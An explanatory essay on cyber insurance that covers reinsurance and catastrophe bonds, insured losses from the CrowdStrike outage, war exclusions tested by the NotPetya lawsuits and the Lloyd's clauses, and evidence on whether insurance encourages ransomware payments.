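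The remaining risk is still too much for many insurers to keep. From 2022 to 2024, insurers passed on 50 to 75 per cent of the world's cyber premiums to reinsurers. Most of this reinsurance is quota share, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of both premiums and claims. If the insurer in the example passed on half of its original business, the bad year would cost it $1.15 billion instead of $2.3 billion, but it would also have only half the premium, so its risk relative to its size would be the same. Excess-of-loss reinsurance, which the chatbot insurer bought, pays only for losses above a set amount, so it reduces the insurer's losses in the worst years. Cyber insurers are using more of it, according to NAIC.

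One cloud failure could produce claims from every insurer that a reinsurer covers, but the reinsurer can spread its risk across cyber and unrelated disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes. However, five reinsurers write about 62 per cent of cyber reinsurance premiums, so the supply of cover depends heavily on a few companies' willingness to keep selling it.

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put, say, $100 million into a special company, which holds it in safe assets, and the insurer pays them a return for taking the risk. If a defined cyber catastrophe happens before the bond expires, some or all of the $100 million goes to the insurer. Otherwise the investors get it back. The bond may define a catastrophe by the insurer's own losses, the whole industry's losses or a measure of the event itself, such as the length of a cloud outage. A bond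 tied to an outage pays quickly, but the payout may not match the insurer's actual losses.

Insurers issued the first bonds devoted to cyber risk in 2023 and, by Hinton's account, placed more than $1.3 billion of them in 2025. That is large relative to US premiums of $9.46 billion, but only about 1 per cent of Henderson and colleagues' low estimate of $100 billion for a once-in-206-years event. The bonds also have little record of paying out.

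### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty software update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some airlines, hospitals and banks took days to recover. Like the OVHcloud fire, this was an accident with a shared cause, but on a much larger scale.

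Parametrix, a company that monitors and insures cloud outages, estimated that the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. It estimated that insurance would cover 10 to 20 per cent of that, or roughly $540 million to $1.08 billion. CyberCube, which builds catastrophe models for insurers, estimated insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Both firms published within days, so their figures come from models and are not totals of claims paid. There is no comparably firm figure for the worldwide economic loss, which must have been higher than the Fortune 500's.

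Several policy terms kept the insured loss far below the total. The first was the trigger, the event that must happen before a policy pays. Nobody had attacked CrowdStrike's customers, so policies that covered lost income only after a security breach paid nothing. Clients needed cover for system failure, which includes accidents. NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024) notes that more policies had begun to include failures caused by human error. If a policy treated the failure as a supplier's, the client needed contingent system failure cover, which often had a lower sublimit.

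Policies also had a waiting period, the number of hours an interruption must last before cover begins. Eight to twelve hours is common, so a company that restored its computers by the afternoon might have had no claim. Companies with longer interruptions still bore their retention, which can be several million dollars for a large company, and could recover no more than the policy limit. Parametrix gave large retentions and low limits as the main reasons insurance covered only a small share of the losses.

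Suppose a retailer lost $30 million at a steady rate over 36 hours, and its policy covered system failure with a 12-hour waiting period, a $5 million retention and a $5 million sublimit. The waiting period would exclude the first $10 million and the retention another $5 million. Of the remaining $15 million, the insurer would pay only the $5 million sublimit. That is 17 per cent of the retailer's loss, which is within Parametrix's range. The retailer would recover nothing if its policy covered only attacks. Companies could also try to recover losses from CrowdStrike. Delta Air Lines, which put its loss at about $500 million, sued it.

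The CrowdStrike outage was minor for insurers. CyberCube's range of estimated losses equals roughly 3 to 10 per cent of a year's cyber premiums worldwide, and the US loss ratio for 2024 stayed below 50 per cent, according to AM Best's *Best's Market Segment Report*. The limits worked as insurers intended, and clients bore most of the cost. But the outage was a fairly mild test, because CrowdStrike wanted the computers working again and published repair instructions the same day. An attacker with the same access could have destroyed data and tried to obstruct the recovery. A later Microsoft outage was similar in scale, with insured losses estimated at $100 million to $700 million, Claims Journal reported in November 2026.

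### Did insurers retreat?

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats cyber insurance as the precedent for AI. In its account, exclusions appeared in the late 1990s, specialist policies followed in the 2010s, and the market took about 20 years to mature. "Retreat" can mean that insurers stop selling cover, charge more for it, or sell less of it in each policy. Cyber insurers did these things to very different degrees.

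Insurers withdrew little cyber cover outright. The number of policies in force fell by 6.8 per cent in 2021, or about 270,000, and by 2023 had passed its earlier peak. Some of the fall may have been clients refusing to pay higher prices. Insurers responded much more by raising prices, but most of the increase happened in two years and has since partly reversed. They also narrowed cover for events that hit many clients at once, and this change has lasted longer, although they have recently widened other parts of their policies.

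Insurers retreated more clearly in property and general liability insurance. Many of those policies neither mentioned nor excluded cyber losses, which is known as silent coverage, and insurers faced large claims on them after the NotPetya malware attack of 2017. In 2019 Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, told its members to state in every policy whether cyber losses were covered. In a Bank of England stress test in 2022, silent coverage accounted for only about 7 per cent of insurers' losses in each cyber scenario, much less than in 2019. Insurers had moved the risk into policies for which they charged explicitly, but companies that did not buy one had less cover than before.

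AM Best's Fred Eslami, quoted in *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand*, says that for several years big companies have shifted cyber risk to captives, which are insurance companies they own. NAIC's figures exclude captives, so a fall in premiums can partly reflect companies moving to them.

### How much of the loss is insured?

Estimates of the cyber insurance market's size vary by year and by what they include. Munich Re put world premiums at $15.3 billion for 2024. Dyson reports Munich Re's 2025 figure as nearly $15 billion, while AM Best, cited in Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026), reports it as more than $16 billion. Some totals also include errors-and-omissions cover for technology companies, which pays when their products or services fail a customer.

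None of this explains why the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey give a figure of about $16.5 billion for the United States alone. The highest US total in NAIC's reports is $9.84 billion, for 2023. In the same year the broker Howden put the world market at $16.66 billion, and NAIC calculated the American share of that as 59 per cent. Abraham and Sharkey's figure is so close to Howden's that it is probably a world total mislabelled as a US one.

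Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers about 1 per cent of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. The estimate is very rough, because published totals for those losses range from $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year. If insurers pay out half of $15 billion in premiums, they cover 0.75 per cent of the lower total and less than 0.1 per cent of the higher one. The totals can also include harm that is hard to measure, such as damage to a company's reputation.

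For companies that do have a policy, insurance adequately covered more than 95 per cent of the average data-breach loss and 90 per cent of the average first-party loss, according to the broker Willis's study of 5,500 claims from 2013 to 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Doing its Job*, 2026). Willis has a commercial interest in the result because it arranges insurance, and averages reveal little about how well the largest losses are covered. For example, UnitedHealth put the cost of the attack it suffered in 2024 at $2.87 billion, while one estimate puts the most cover a large company can buy at around $750 million.

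Much of the gap comes from companies with no policy. In North America and Europe, 60 to 70 per cent of large companies buy cyber cover, but only 10 to 20 per cent of small and medium-sized ones do. Currat and colleagues think weak demand matters more than short supply, because insurers say they could sell more and falling prices have not attracted many new buyers. In a Munich Re survey, a third of respondents gave price as a reason for not buying, and about a quarter did not know cyber insurance existed.

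## Do war exclusions keep state-backed cyberattacks out of cover?

Cyber insurers now generally exclude a state-backed attack only if it is part of a war or does serious damage to a country. They adopted these exclusions after the NotPetya attack of 2017, when property insurers tried to refuse large claims under a much older war clause. That clause failed in court, and no court has yet ruled on the new exclusions.

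### Why insurers exclude war

War losses are both correlated and deliberate, because a war can damage thousands of insured buildings at once and an enemy chooses which ones. Insurers at Lloyd's began to exclude war from marine policies in the eighteenth century, according to expert evidence in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a ruling by the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court. In a 1992 case about the herbicide Agent Orange, the same court explained that insurers exclude war because they base premiums on civilian accidents and deaths, which are a poor guide to battlefield dangers, and because the losses can be enormous.

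The phrase "hostile or warlike action", or similar wording, has appeared in war exclusions since the 1950s. Insurers were still using it in property policies when NotPetya struck.

### How NotPetya spread

In the spring of 2017 attackers hid a back door in updates to M.E.Doc, a program that businesses in Ukraine use to send tax data to the government. On 27 June the NotPetya malware spread through the companies that had installed the updates, encrypting files and displaying a ransom demand. Some victims paid, but The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit* describes NotPetya as a destructive attack posing as ransomware.

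The American drug company Merck had a server in Ukraine that checked for M.E.Doc updates automatically. From there the malware reached about 10,000 of Merck's computers around the world in 90 seconds, 20,000 in five minutes and more than 40,000 in all. Merck said the attack disrupted its manufacturing, research and sales. NotPetya spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected Rosneft, the country's largest oil producer. The worldwide damage reportedly exceeded $10 billion. The British and American governments publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack.

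### Merck v. ACE

Carrier Management (2023) reported that Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion. Merck claimed on 26 property policies, not on cyber insurance. These were "all risks" policies, which cover any physical loss they do not exclude, and they expressly counted corrupted data and software as physical loss. Together they provided up to $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible.

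The insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely behind NotPetya. The insurers argued that "hostile" applied to anything a government did out of ill will.

The trial court ruled for Merck in December 2021. It pointed out that the insurers knew states carried out cyberattacks and had not changed the exclusion's old wording, so Merck could reasonably expect it to cover only traditional warfare. The Appellate Division upheld the ruling on 1 May 2023. By then many insurers had settled, and the remaining eight were disputing $699 million of cover. The appeal judges held that the exclusion required military action, applying the usual rule that courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve any ambiguity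 in the policyholder's favour.

The New Jersey judges also looked at how courts had treated similar clauses. One court had applied a war exclusion to a milk plant near Saigon that burned down after a military flare drifted onto it. Another had refused to apply one to a Pan Am airliner that was hijacked and blown up. The judges found no case comparable to an attack on a company that supplied accounting software to civilian businesses.

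Neither court decided whether Russia was responsible. The Appellate Division found that the clause did not apply to an attack of this kind, even if a government had ordered it, but declined to say which cyberattacks the clause might exclude. The remaining insurers settled with Merck on confidential terms in January 2024, shortly before New Jersey's Supreme Court was due to hear a further appeal.

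*What is Hostile or Warlike?*, by Kennedys, a law firm that often acts for insurers, objects that the trial court read the word "traditional" into the clause, ignored the meaning of "hostile" and relied on cases from before the internet. The objection has some force, since the clause expressly applied in peacetime and Russia and Ukraine had been in armed conflict since 2014 anyway. But the insurers could have named cyberattacks in the clause if they had wanted to exclude them.

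### Mondelez v. Zurich

Mondelez, the maker of Oreo biscuits, lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops to NotPetya and claimed more than $100 million from Zurich American. *'Act Of War' Questions In Cyberattack Insurance Case* (Garrie and Rosen, 2019) confirms that this too was an all-risk property policy, although some news reports call it cyber insurance. The policy expressly covered damage from "the malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction".

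Zurich at first agreed to advance $10 million. On 1 June 2018 it refused the claim under a clause much like the one in Merck's policies, but it withdrew the refusal on 18 July. In a presentation to the European Law Institute, Masters (2022) suggests that Zurich may have changed course because it had described NotPetya as ransomware that March. Mondelez sued in October. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the trial was close to its end when the companies settled in late 2022. They settled on undisclosed terms, so the case produced no ruling on the exclusion.

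### The new clauses

The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), a trade body for insurers at Lloyd's, published four model exclusions for cyber policies on 25 November 2021. Both NotPetya lawsuits had been running for three years by then, but the Merck trial ruling came eleven days later.

Lloyd's then made an exclusion compulsory in all its standalone cyber policies from 31 March 2023, through Market Bulletin Y5381 of 16 August 2022 (Clifford Chance, *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion*, 2023). Insurers had to exclude war and any state-backed attack that significantly impaired a state's security or its ability to function, and to set out how the parties would attribute an attack to a state. The rule did not bind insurers outside Lloyd's, though Munich Re supported it and published a similar clause.

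Press accounts often describe the bulletin as a ban on covering state-backed attacks, but it left insurers free to cover the less damaging ones. The revised model clauses, which the LMA issued on 18 January 2023, exclude different amounts:

- **LMA5564** excludes every cyber operation by a state.
- **LMA5565 and LMA5566** exclude operations that are part of a war or that seriously harm a state. LMA5565 also sets lower limits for other state operations.
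- **LMA5567** has the same exclusions as LMA5566, but if an attack outside a war seriously harms one state, it keeps cover for computers located elsewhere.

*Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries* (Araullo, 2026) reports that LMA5567 is the most widely adopted of the clauses. Each clause has an "A" version with a rule for attribution and a "B" version without one. The 2021 drafts also excluded retaliatory cyberattacks between certain powerful states. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2023) notes that the revision dropped this exclusion.

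### What an insurer has to show

An insurer that relies on the LMA's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (LMA5567A) has to establish that the attack was carried out "by, at the direction of, or under the control of a state". The 2021 wording, "by or on behalf of a state", was arguably broader. Insurance Journal's commentary suggests that the change leaves attacks by patriotic volunteers covered, because a government may welcome such attacks without directing them.

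For the exclusion to apply outside a war, the attack must also have a "major detrimental impact" on a state's security or defence, or on its functioning through the loss of an essential service. Essential services include banks, hospitals and utilities, but the list is open-ended. If the attack is part of a war, or of immediate preparations for one, the insurer does not have to show any particular level of harm. War means armed conflict involving physical force, whether declared or not.

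The rule for attribution changed most between the two versions. Under the *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* of 2021, the main factor in attributing an attack was whether the government of the country where the affected computer was located blamed another state. While that government was deciding, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible and pay nothing. If the government took unreasonably long or reached no conclusion, the insurer had to prove attribution from other evidence.

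The earlier rule could have been awkward to apply to NotPetya. A company with infected machines in several countries would have had to consider several governments' views, and for a machine in Moscow the main factor would have been whether Russia blamed another state. Under the 2023 rule, both parties are instead to consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" is available, which may include a government's statement. The insurer can no longer withhold payment while attribution is undecided, and it still bears the burden of proof.

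### One attack under five clauses

Suppose the intelligence service of country R plants destructive code in an update to payroll software used in country U, and everybody accepts that R was responsible. The code spreads through the network of an American manufacturer with an office in U. The manufacturer loses $10 million in U and $50 million in the United States, but essential services in the United States keep running. Without an exclusion, the manufacturer's policy would pay the full $60 million.

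The payout depends on the clause, on whether the attack shuts down hospitals and banks across U, and on whether it is part of a war between R and U. The table includes the old property clause, three LMA clauses, and a clause from the broker Marsh that gives broader cover, which continues outside the warring states even when the attack is part of a war.

| Clause | Minor harm to U, no war | Serious harm to U, no war | Serious harm to U, part of a war |
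|---|---|---|---|
| "Hostile or warlike action", as read in *Merck* | $60 million | $60 million | Probably nothing |
| LMA5564A | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| LMA5566A | $60 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| LMA5567A | $60 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| Marsh's clause | $60 million | $50 million | $50 million |

Under LMA5567A, the computer's location matters, not the business's. If the American factory had stopped because it depended on a server in U, the insurer could probably exclude that loss too.

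The last column also matters for NotPetya. Under LMA5567A, the dispute would have been over whether the attack was part of a war, instead of whether it was "warlike". An insurer could have refused Merck's losses in New Jersey as well as those in Ukraine if NotPetya was part of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, but the New Jersey losses would have been covered if it was a separate act of sabotage.

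Lloyd's considers clauses like Marsh's too risky for ordinary policies. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), a bulletin from Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, barred them starting in January 2025. Insurers at Lloyd's may still cover cyberattacks that form part of a war, but they must do so explicitly, for instance in a separate product. By August 2026 insurers were again selling cover for state-backed attacks, as Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber war cover makes a comeback* reported.

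### Do the clauses limit the insurer's worst loss?

The main argument for the clauses, which Turk makes, is that a state may attack to disrupt a whole country, so its attacks may be designed to cause the shared losses that insurers can least afford. Turk accepts that many state-backed attacks pose no such danger and that shared losses have other causes. For example, a war exclusion would not have reduced claims from the CrowdStrike outage, which was an accident.

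A war exclusion could greatly reduce the capital an insurer needs. In the earlier pool of 10,000 correlated policies, a common failure with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year cost the insurer $2.3 billion. If that failure were always an excluded state attack, and the exclusion were certain to hold, the insurer would need roughly $25 million of capital beyond its expected claims instead of $2.2 billion. It could then charge much less to cover everything else.

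But the exclusion only works if courts uphold it. Suppose the insurer thinks a court would have a 60 per cent chance of rejecting it. The chance of the $2.3 billion bill is then 0.6 per cent a year, still more than one in 200, so under Solvency II the insurer would need about as much capital as before. Legal uncertainty is also a correlated risk, because a ruling against the clause could affect every policy with the same wording.

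These exclusions leave courts a lot to decide. Allens' *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022) raises the question of when disruption becomes "major", and warns that a bank or hospital might lose its cover simply because it was the victim of a large attack. Under some later wordings, harm to the insured company alone does not trigger the exclusion.

Attribution is harder to address in policy wording. Investigators need time, attackers hide behind criminal groups and false identities, and a government may keep its evidence secret or stay silent for diplomatic reasons. Meanwhile, the client needs money to restore its systems. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* suggests that insurers may pay for the emergency response while reserving the right to refuse the rest of the claim. That helps in the first few weeks, but the client still doesn't know whether it will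 be paid for lost sales, which may be most of the loss. If the evidence never becomes clear, the burden of proof favours the client, though perhaps only after years of litigation. Merck notified its insurers in July 2017 and reached the last settlements six and a half years later.

The variety of wordings makes disputes more likely. The LMA lists more than 30 *Cyber war clauses* that meet the Lloyd's requirements, and over a third of them have no rule for attribution. Large companies usually buy cover in layers from many insurers, as Merck did. Araullo reports that some of Marsh's clients have five or more different war exclusions in one such programme, so some of their insurers might have to pay for an attack that others could exclude.

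### The record so far

An attack in March 2026 could have tested the new clauses. On 11 March, less than two weeks after an armed conflict began between the United States and Iran, an attack wiped computers at Stryker, an American maker of medical devices. Nobody demanded a ransom. Handala, a group linked to Iran, claimed responsibility and said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems. Stryker's chief executive put the damage at 40,000 laptops, according to Healthcare Dive.

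On 19 March the Justice Department announced that it had seized Handala's websites, and said that Iran's intelligence ministry had used one of them to claim credit for the attack. Four days later Araullo reported that the US government had still not formally determined who was responsible. An insurer could have cited the department's statement as evidence of state control, but a client could have replied that claiming credit for an attack does not prove that the ministry carried it out.

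The loss of 40,000 laptops at one manufacturer would probably not count as a major detrimental impact on the United States. An insurer would have had a better chance of arguing that the attack was part of the war, in which case it would not have needed to show such an impact. Handala called the attack retaliation for cyberattacks on Iran's allies. But Stryker does not appear to have had a cyber policy, according to Haynes Boone's *Repko in Healthcare Info Security* (2026).

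In August 2026 US prosecutors charged 17 hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards with breaking into companies. Rosanes (2026) concluded in *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* that cyber policies should probably cover such intrusions, but that slow attribution and mismatched exclusions can delay claims. Mishcon de Reya's *Insurance issues arising from the conflict in Iran* (2026) describes the Lloyd's exclusions as untested in the courts. Insurers and clients settle most claims privately, so nobody outside the market knows how often insurers have used the exclusions to refuse or reduce payment.

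Some insurers rely less on identifying who was behind an attack. Lloyd's also accepts wordings that combine an exclusion for widespread infrastructure failure with one that depends on whether a state responds with force. Infrastructure exclusions and widespread-event limits apply regardless of who caused the failure. When an exclusion depends on who acted and why, an intelligence agency may hold the best evidence and never publish it. Insurers could face a similar shortage of evidence if a clause depended on what an AI agent intended.

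## Do ransomware attackers choose insured victims?

Critics accuse cyber insurers of encouraging ransomware, because the attackers want money and insurance can enable victims to pay more. There is little evidence that attackers choose victims because they are insured, but better evidence that they look for an insurance policy once they are inside a company's network, and that insured victims who pay a ransom pay a larger one.

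### Four separate claims

The accusation usually combines several claims:

- Attackers seek out insured companies.
- Insured victims pay ransoms more often.
- Insured victims who pay hand over larger sums.
- Insured companies take less care to prevent attacks.

Only the claim about care describes ordinary moral hazard, the kind that led the insured chatbot company to cancel its checking service. The others are about how attackers choose victims and how the two sides bargain after security has failed. An insurer can respond to carelessness by requiring better login controls, but those controls don't affect what a criminal demands after breaking in and reading the policy.

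### The attacker's decision

A criminal who cares only about money will attack if the ransom multiplied by the chance of payment exceeds the cost of the attack. Suppose an attack costs $40,000 and an uninsured victim has a 30 per cent chance of paying a $100,000 ransom. The attacker would receive $30,000 on average and lose money. If insurance raises the ransom to $200,000 and the chance of payment to 50 per cent, the average payment rises to $100,000 and the attack becomes profitable.

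Either change alone would have been enough. The attack would be worth $50,000 if insurance raised only the chance of payment, and $60,000 if it raised only the ransom.

Insurance can encourage ransomware even if attackers don't know who is insured. If a share *q* of companies has a policy, an attack on a random company is worth $30,000 + $70,000*q* on average, which exceeds $40,000 once more than one company in seven is insured. Criminals would then attack insured and uninsured companies at the same rate, because they could not tell them apart. Equal attack rates therefore don't show that insurance has no effect on ransomware.

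The result also depends on how much an attack costs. If it cost only $25,000, attacking either insured or uninsured victims would be profitable, and insurance would affect the criminals' income more than their decision to attack.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) makes a similar calculation with real data. It multiplies a 30 per cent chance of payment by a typical ransom of $550,000, which gives about $165,000 for each attack that succeeds technically. Both inputs are uncertain. The 30 per cent comes from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, but 56 per cent of victims in a survey by the security company Sophos had paid and recovered their data.

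### Do attackers seek out insured companies?

The best-known evidence for targeting is a March 2021 interview with "Unknown", a representative of the ransomware gang REvil, in The Record's *I scrounged through the trash heaps… now I’m a millionaire*. Asked whether the gang's operators targeted organisations with cyber insurance, Unknown called them "one of the tastiest morsels" and spoke of hacking insurers first to get their customer lists (quoted in Cluley, *Ransomware gang says it targets firms with cyber insurance*). The Record could not verify Unknown's claims. According to Krebs on Security's *Germany Doxes “UNKN,” Head of RU Ransomware Gangs REvil, GandCrab* (2026), German authorities have since named the person they believe used the alias. If they are right, Unknown led the gang and knew how it chose victims, but also had good reason to boast and to frighten companies.

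MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues looked for firmer evidence in *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (2023), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. They interviewed 65 specialists in 2021 and 2022 and held a workshop with 49 participants. They found that criminals mostly break in by methods that catch whoever is vulnerable, such as mass emails and automated scans for badly protected remote-access systems. Some gangs buy access from brokers, whose advertisements typically give a victim's country, industry, revenue and number of computers. One advertisement mentioned insurance, but such mentions did not appear to be common.

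MacColl and colleagues concluded that there was no firm public evidence that criminals regularly seek out insured organisations. Nearly half of their interviewees worked in insurance, but the evidence from the advertisements does not depend on anyone's opinion. A more direct test compares companies that buy cover with similar companies that do not, before and after the purchase. One such analysis, written for insurance buyers, found no evidence that buying a policy raised the risk of an attack. Such a comparison would miss the effect in the random-attack example, where insurance makes attacks on everybody more profitable.

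Attackers do look for policies after they break in. A Conti gang training manual that became public in 2021 told attackers to search victims' files for words such as "insurance", "policy", "endorsement" and "underwriting". By then they have already spent part of the $40,000, so the policy is mainly useful for setting the ransom. It may still influence which victims they pursue, because a gang can have access to more networks than it has time to exploit.

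### Do insured victims pay more often?

The most detailed figures come from the Netherlands. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Ransomware Economics*, combined attacks reported to the Dutch police from 2019 to 2022 with cases from an incident response company, which helps victims investigate an attack and recover. After removing duplicates, failed attacks and attacks on individuals, they had 481 cases. They knew the insurance status, and whether the victim had paid, in 382 of them:

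| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 75 | 307 |
| Victims who paid | 33 (44%) | 75 (24%) |
| Average ransom among those who paid | €708,105 | €133,016 |

Insured victims were nearly twice as likely to pay as uninsured ones, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Meurs and colleagues therefore used a hurdle model, which first estimates what affects whether a victim pays and then what affects the amount among those who pay. They controlled for the year, the victim's revenue, the state of its backups, whether the attackers had stolen data, and whether the case came from the police or the response company. With these controls, insurance had no detectable effect on whether victims paid.

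The estimate behind this result is so uncertain that insurance could have cut the odds of payment by two-thirds or nearly doubled them. The model may also miss part of insurance's effect, because it holds the use of the response company constant. Insurers often arrange such help, and victims who used the company paid far more often than those who only went to the police. If insurance leads victims to use the company, and using it makes them more likely to pay, the model doesn't count that effect. But victims in the worst trouble may be the ones who call for help, which could also explain why they paid more often.

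In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) divided each negotiation into stages and again found no evidence that insurance raised payment rates. They used the same 481 incidents, so the result does not independently confirm the earlier finding. They attribute it to cyber policies usually covering lost income as well as ransoms.

Suppose a company will lose $300,000 in an outage if it refuses to pay a ransom. Without insurance, it would pay up to $300,000. If a policy reimburses 90 per cent of ransoms and nothing else, the company bears only a tenth of the ransom, so it would pay up to $3 million. But if the policy also reimburses 90 per cent of the outage losses, refusing costs the company only $30,000, so it would again pay no more than $300,000.

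Critics also say that insurers push clients to pay because a ransom can be cheaper than a long outage. Almost everyone MacColl and colleagues interviewed denied that insurers advise clients on whether to pay. The best-known counterexample is Lake City, Florida, where a spokesperson said in 2019 that the insurer "made the decision for us". Someone involved in that case told the researchers that the advice had come from an outside lawyer.

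Insurers don't seem to block ransom payments either. Many policies require the insurer's consent before it will reimburse a ransom, and insurers describe payment as a last resort, but few policies define "last resort". One American broker had never seen an insurer refuse a client who had decided to pay. A director at a ransomware recovery company recalled that a few years earlier victims had been paying when they had other options, so insurance may have encouraged payment more then than it did by the time of the interviews.

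### Do insured victims pay larger ransoms?

The Dutch data give more support to this claim. Among victims who paid, the average ransom was 5.3 times as large for the insured as for the uninsured. In the hurdle model, the ratio falls to 2.8, with a plausible range of roughly 1.6 to 4.9. Computer Weekly wrongly reported that insured companies paid "2.7 times more frequently", but the finding is about the size of ransoms, not how often victims pay.

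A larger ransom is enough to change the attacker's decision. If insured and uninsured victims in the earlier example were equally likely to pay, but insured victims paid 2.8 times as much, attacking an insured company would be worth $84,000, still more than twice the cost of the attack.

Part of the difference may come from selection, because larger companies are more likely to have insurance and also have more money. Meurs's doctoral research, summarised in the University of Twente's *Ransomware UT PhD offers new insights*, found that companies with more than 250 employees paid the highest ransoms. Controlling for revenue removes some of this effect, but companies that depend heavily on their computers may be more likely to buy insurance and also pay more to get their systems back. The model did not include a measure of that dependence, and its data covered only 33 insured victims who paid.

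The same data show how selection effects can mislead. Among victims who paid, those with fully recoverable backups paid €1.5 million on average, about 30 times as much as those with no backups. Backups presumably don't cause large ransoms, but companies with valuable data are more likely to have backups. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the model included the other factors.

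Insurance itself probably also raises ransoms. A small company with $100,000 in the bank cannot pay $300,000 on its own, but a policy may let it. An attacker who has found the policy knows its limit and can reject the victim's claim that it cannot pay. According to MacColl and colleagues, the security company NCC Group studied more than 700 negotiations and found that the theft of a policy severely restricted the victim's options. The 2025 analysis by Meurs and colleagues also found that attackers gave insured victims smaller discounts. MacColl and colleagues caution that nobody knows how often attackers find a policy, and that attackers seem to rely mainly on a victim's revenue when they set a demand.

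### Less care before an attack, more help after it

*Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* models a company's spending on security with and without insurance. In most cases the insured company spends less on preventing a breach but more on limiting the damage afterwards. This result is theoretical, and the model leaves out much of what insurers now do to check clients' security before selling a policy.

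Insurers mainly reply to their critics that they also help victims avoid paying ransoms. A small company that has never dealt with extortion gets access to lawyers, negotiators and technicians, who may know of a free decryption tool or be able to repair damaged backups. Cover for lost income also gives the company time. A ransomware recovery specialist told MacColl and colleagues that victims became less likely to pay if they could delay the decision by even a few days.

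Working backups appear to matter more than insurance. In the Dutch data, 11 per cent of victims with fully recoverable backups paid, against 27 per cent of those with no backups. After controls, fully recoverable backups cut the odds of payment about 27-fold. An effect of that size would cut the insured victim's chance of paying in the earlier example from 50 per cent to under 4 per cent, and the value of the attack from $100,000 to about $7,000. An insurer that got its clients to maintain working backups could therefore make them less profitable targets than uninsured companies, even if their ransoms were larger. Many backups fail, however, though 33 of the 78 victims whose backups were unrecoverable still refused to pay.

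Recent figures from the insurance provider Cowbell fit the industry's argument. Its average ransom payment fell by about 44 per cent between 2022 and 2025, which the company attributes to better negotiation, claims handling and preparation, according to Claims Journal (2026). But it also saw 45 per cent more ransomware attacks last year, and its figures cover only its own clients. The negotiation firm Coveware reported an average payment of $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025, up from $6,000 in 2018. Such averages depend heavily on a few very large payments and on which victims hire the firm.

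*Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) objects that insurance can relieve a victim without changing the criminals' incentives, because the attackers still get paid. Some specialists that victims hire also have mixed incentives. At least one firm reportedly charges a flat fee for negotiating but takes a percentage of every payment it arranges.

### How kidnap insurers keep ransoms down

Insurers have covered kidnapping since the 1930s and face the same worry there. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) cites evidence that concessions to terrorist kidnappers lead to substantially more kidnappings. Yet kidnap insurers have kept ransoms fairly stable, which the economist Anja Shortland attributes to "ransom discipline" in *Kidnap* (2019).

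As part of that discipline, kidnap insurers usually require clients to keep the policy secret, often even from the employees it covers, so that a hostage cannot reveal it. The client has to raise the ransom from its own money and claim it back later. The insurer provides an experienced negotiator, who starts with a low offer and raises it slowly, in smaller and smaller steps, until the kidnappers believe there is no more money to get.

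Insurers also have to restrain each other. If one pays $1 million quickly to free a client's employee, kidnappers will expect $1 million for the next victim, whichever company insures that person. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance*, by Shortland, Tom Keatinge and Jamie MacColl, found that kidnap insurers follow common norms and avoid competing on terms that would destabilise the market. Cyber insurers had not agreed on the best way to negotiate and had no institutions that could put the common interest ahead of each company's own. In a 2022 paper on the lessons for ransomware, Tom Baker and Shortland emphasise that governments support this kind of private control, so insurers may not be able to create it alone.

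The 25 specialists at RUSI's workshop agreed that ransomware negotiators could not simply copy kidnap insurers' methods. A hostage who doesn't know about an insurance policy can't reveal it, but hackers can look for a company's policy in its files. Kidnappers give up their leverage when they release a hostage, whereas hackers can keep a copy of stolen data after promising to delete it. A company losing money every hour may also be unable to bargain slowly.

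Evidence is mixed on whether ransomware victims benefit from negotiating for longer. Meurs and colleagues (2025) examined 237 negotiation transcripts from 23 gangs. In exchanges of ten messages or fewer, no victim got a discount or paid. In those of more than 100 messages, the average discount was 65 per cent and nearly half the victims paid. But victims who intend to pay have more reason to keep writing, so the longer exchanges may not have caused the discounts. In the police and response-company cases, negotiations that lasted more days were less likely to end in payment.

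### Would banning ransom payments help?

If nobody could pay, criminals would have little reason to use ransomware. An imperfect ban on ransom payments would have to be fairly effective to deter attacks. In the earlier example, attacking an insured victim for a $200,000 ransom remains profitable until the chance of payment falls from 50 per cent to below 20 per cent. Criminals could also turn to selling stolen data, and some victims would pay in secret.

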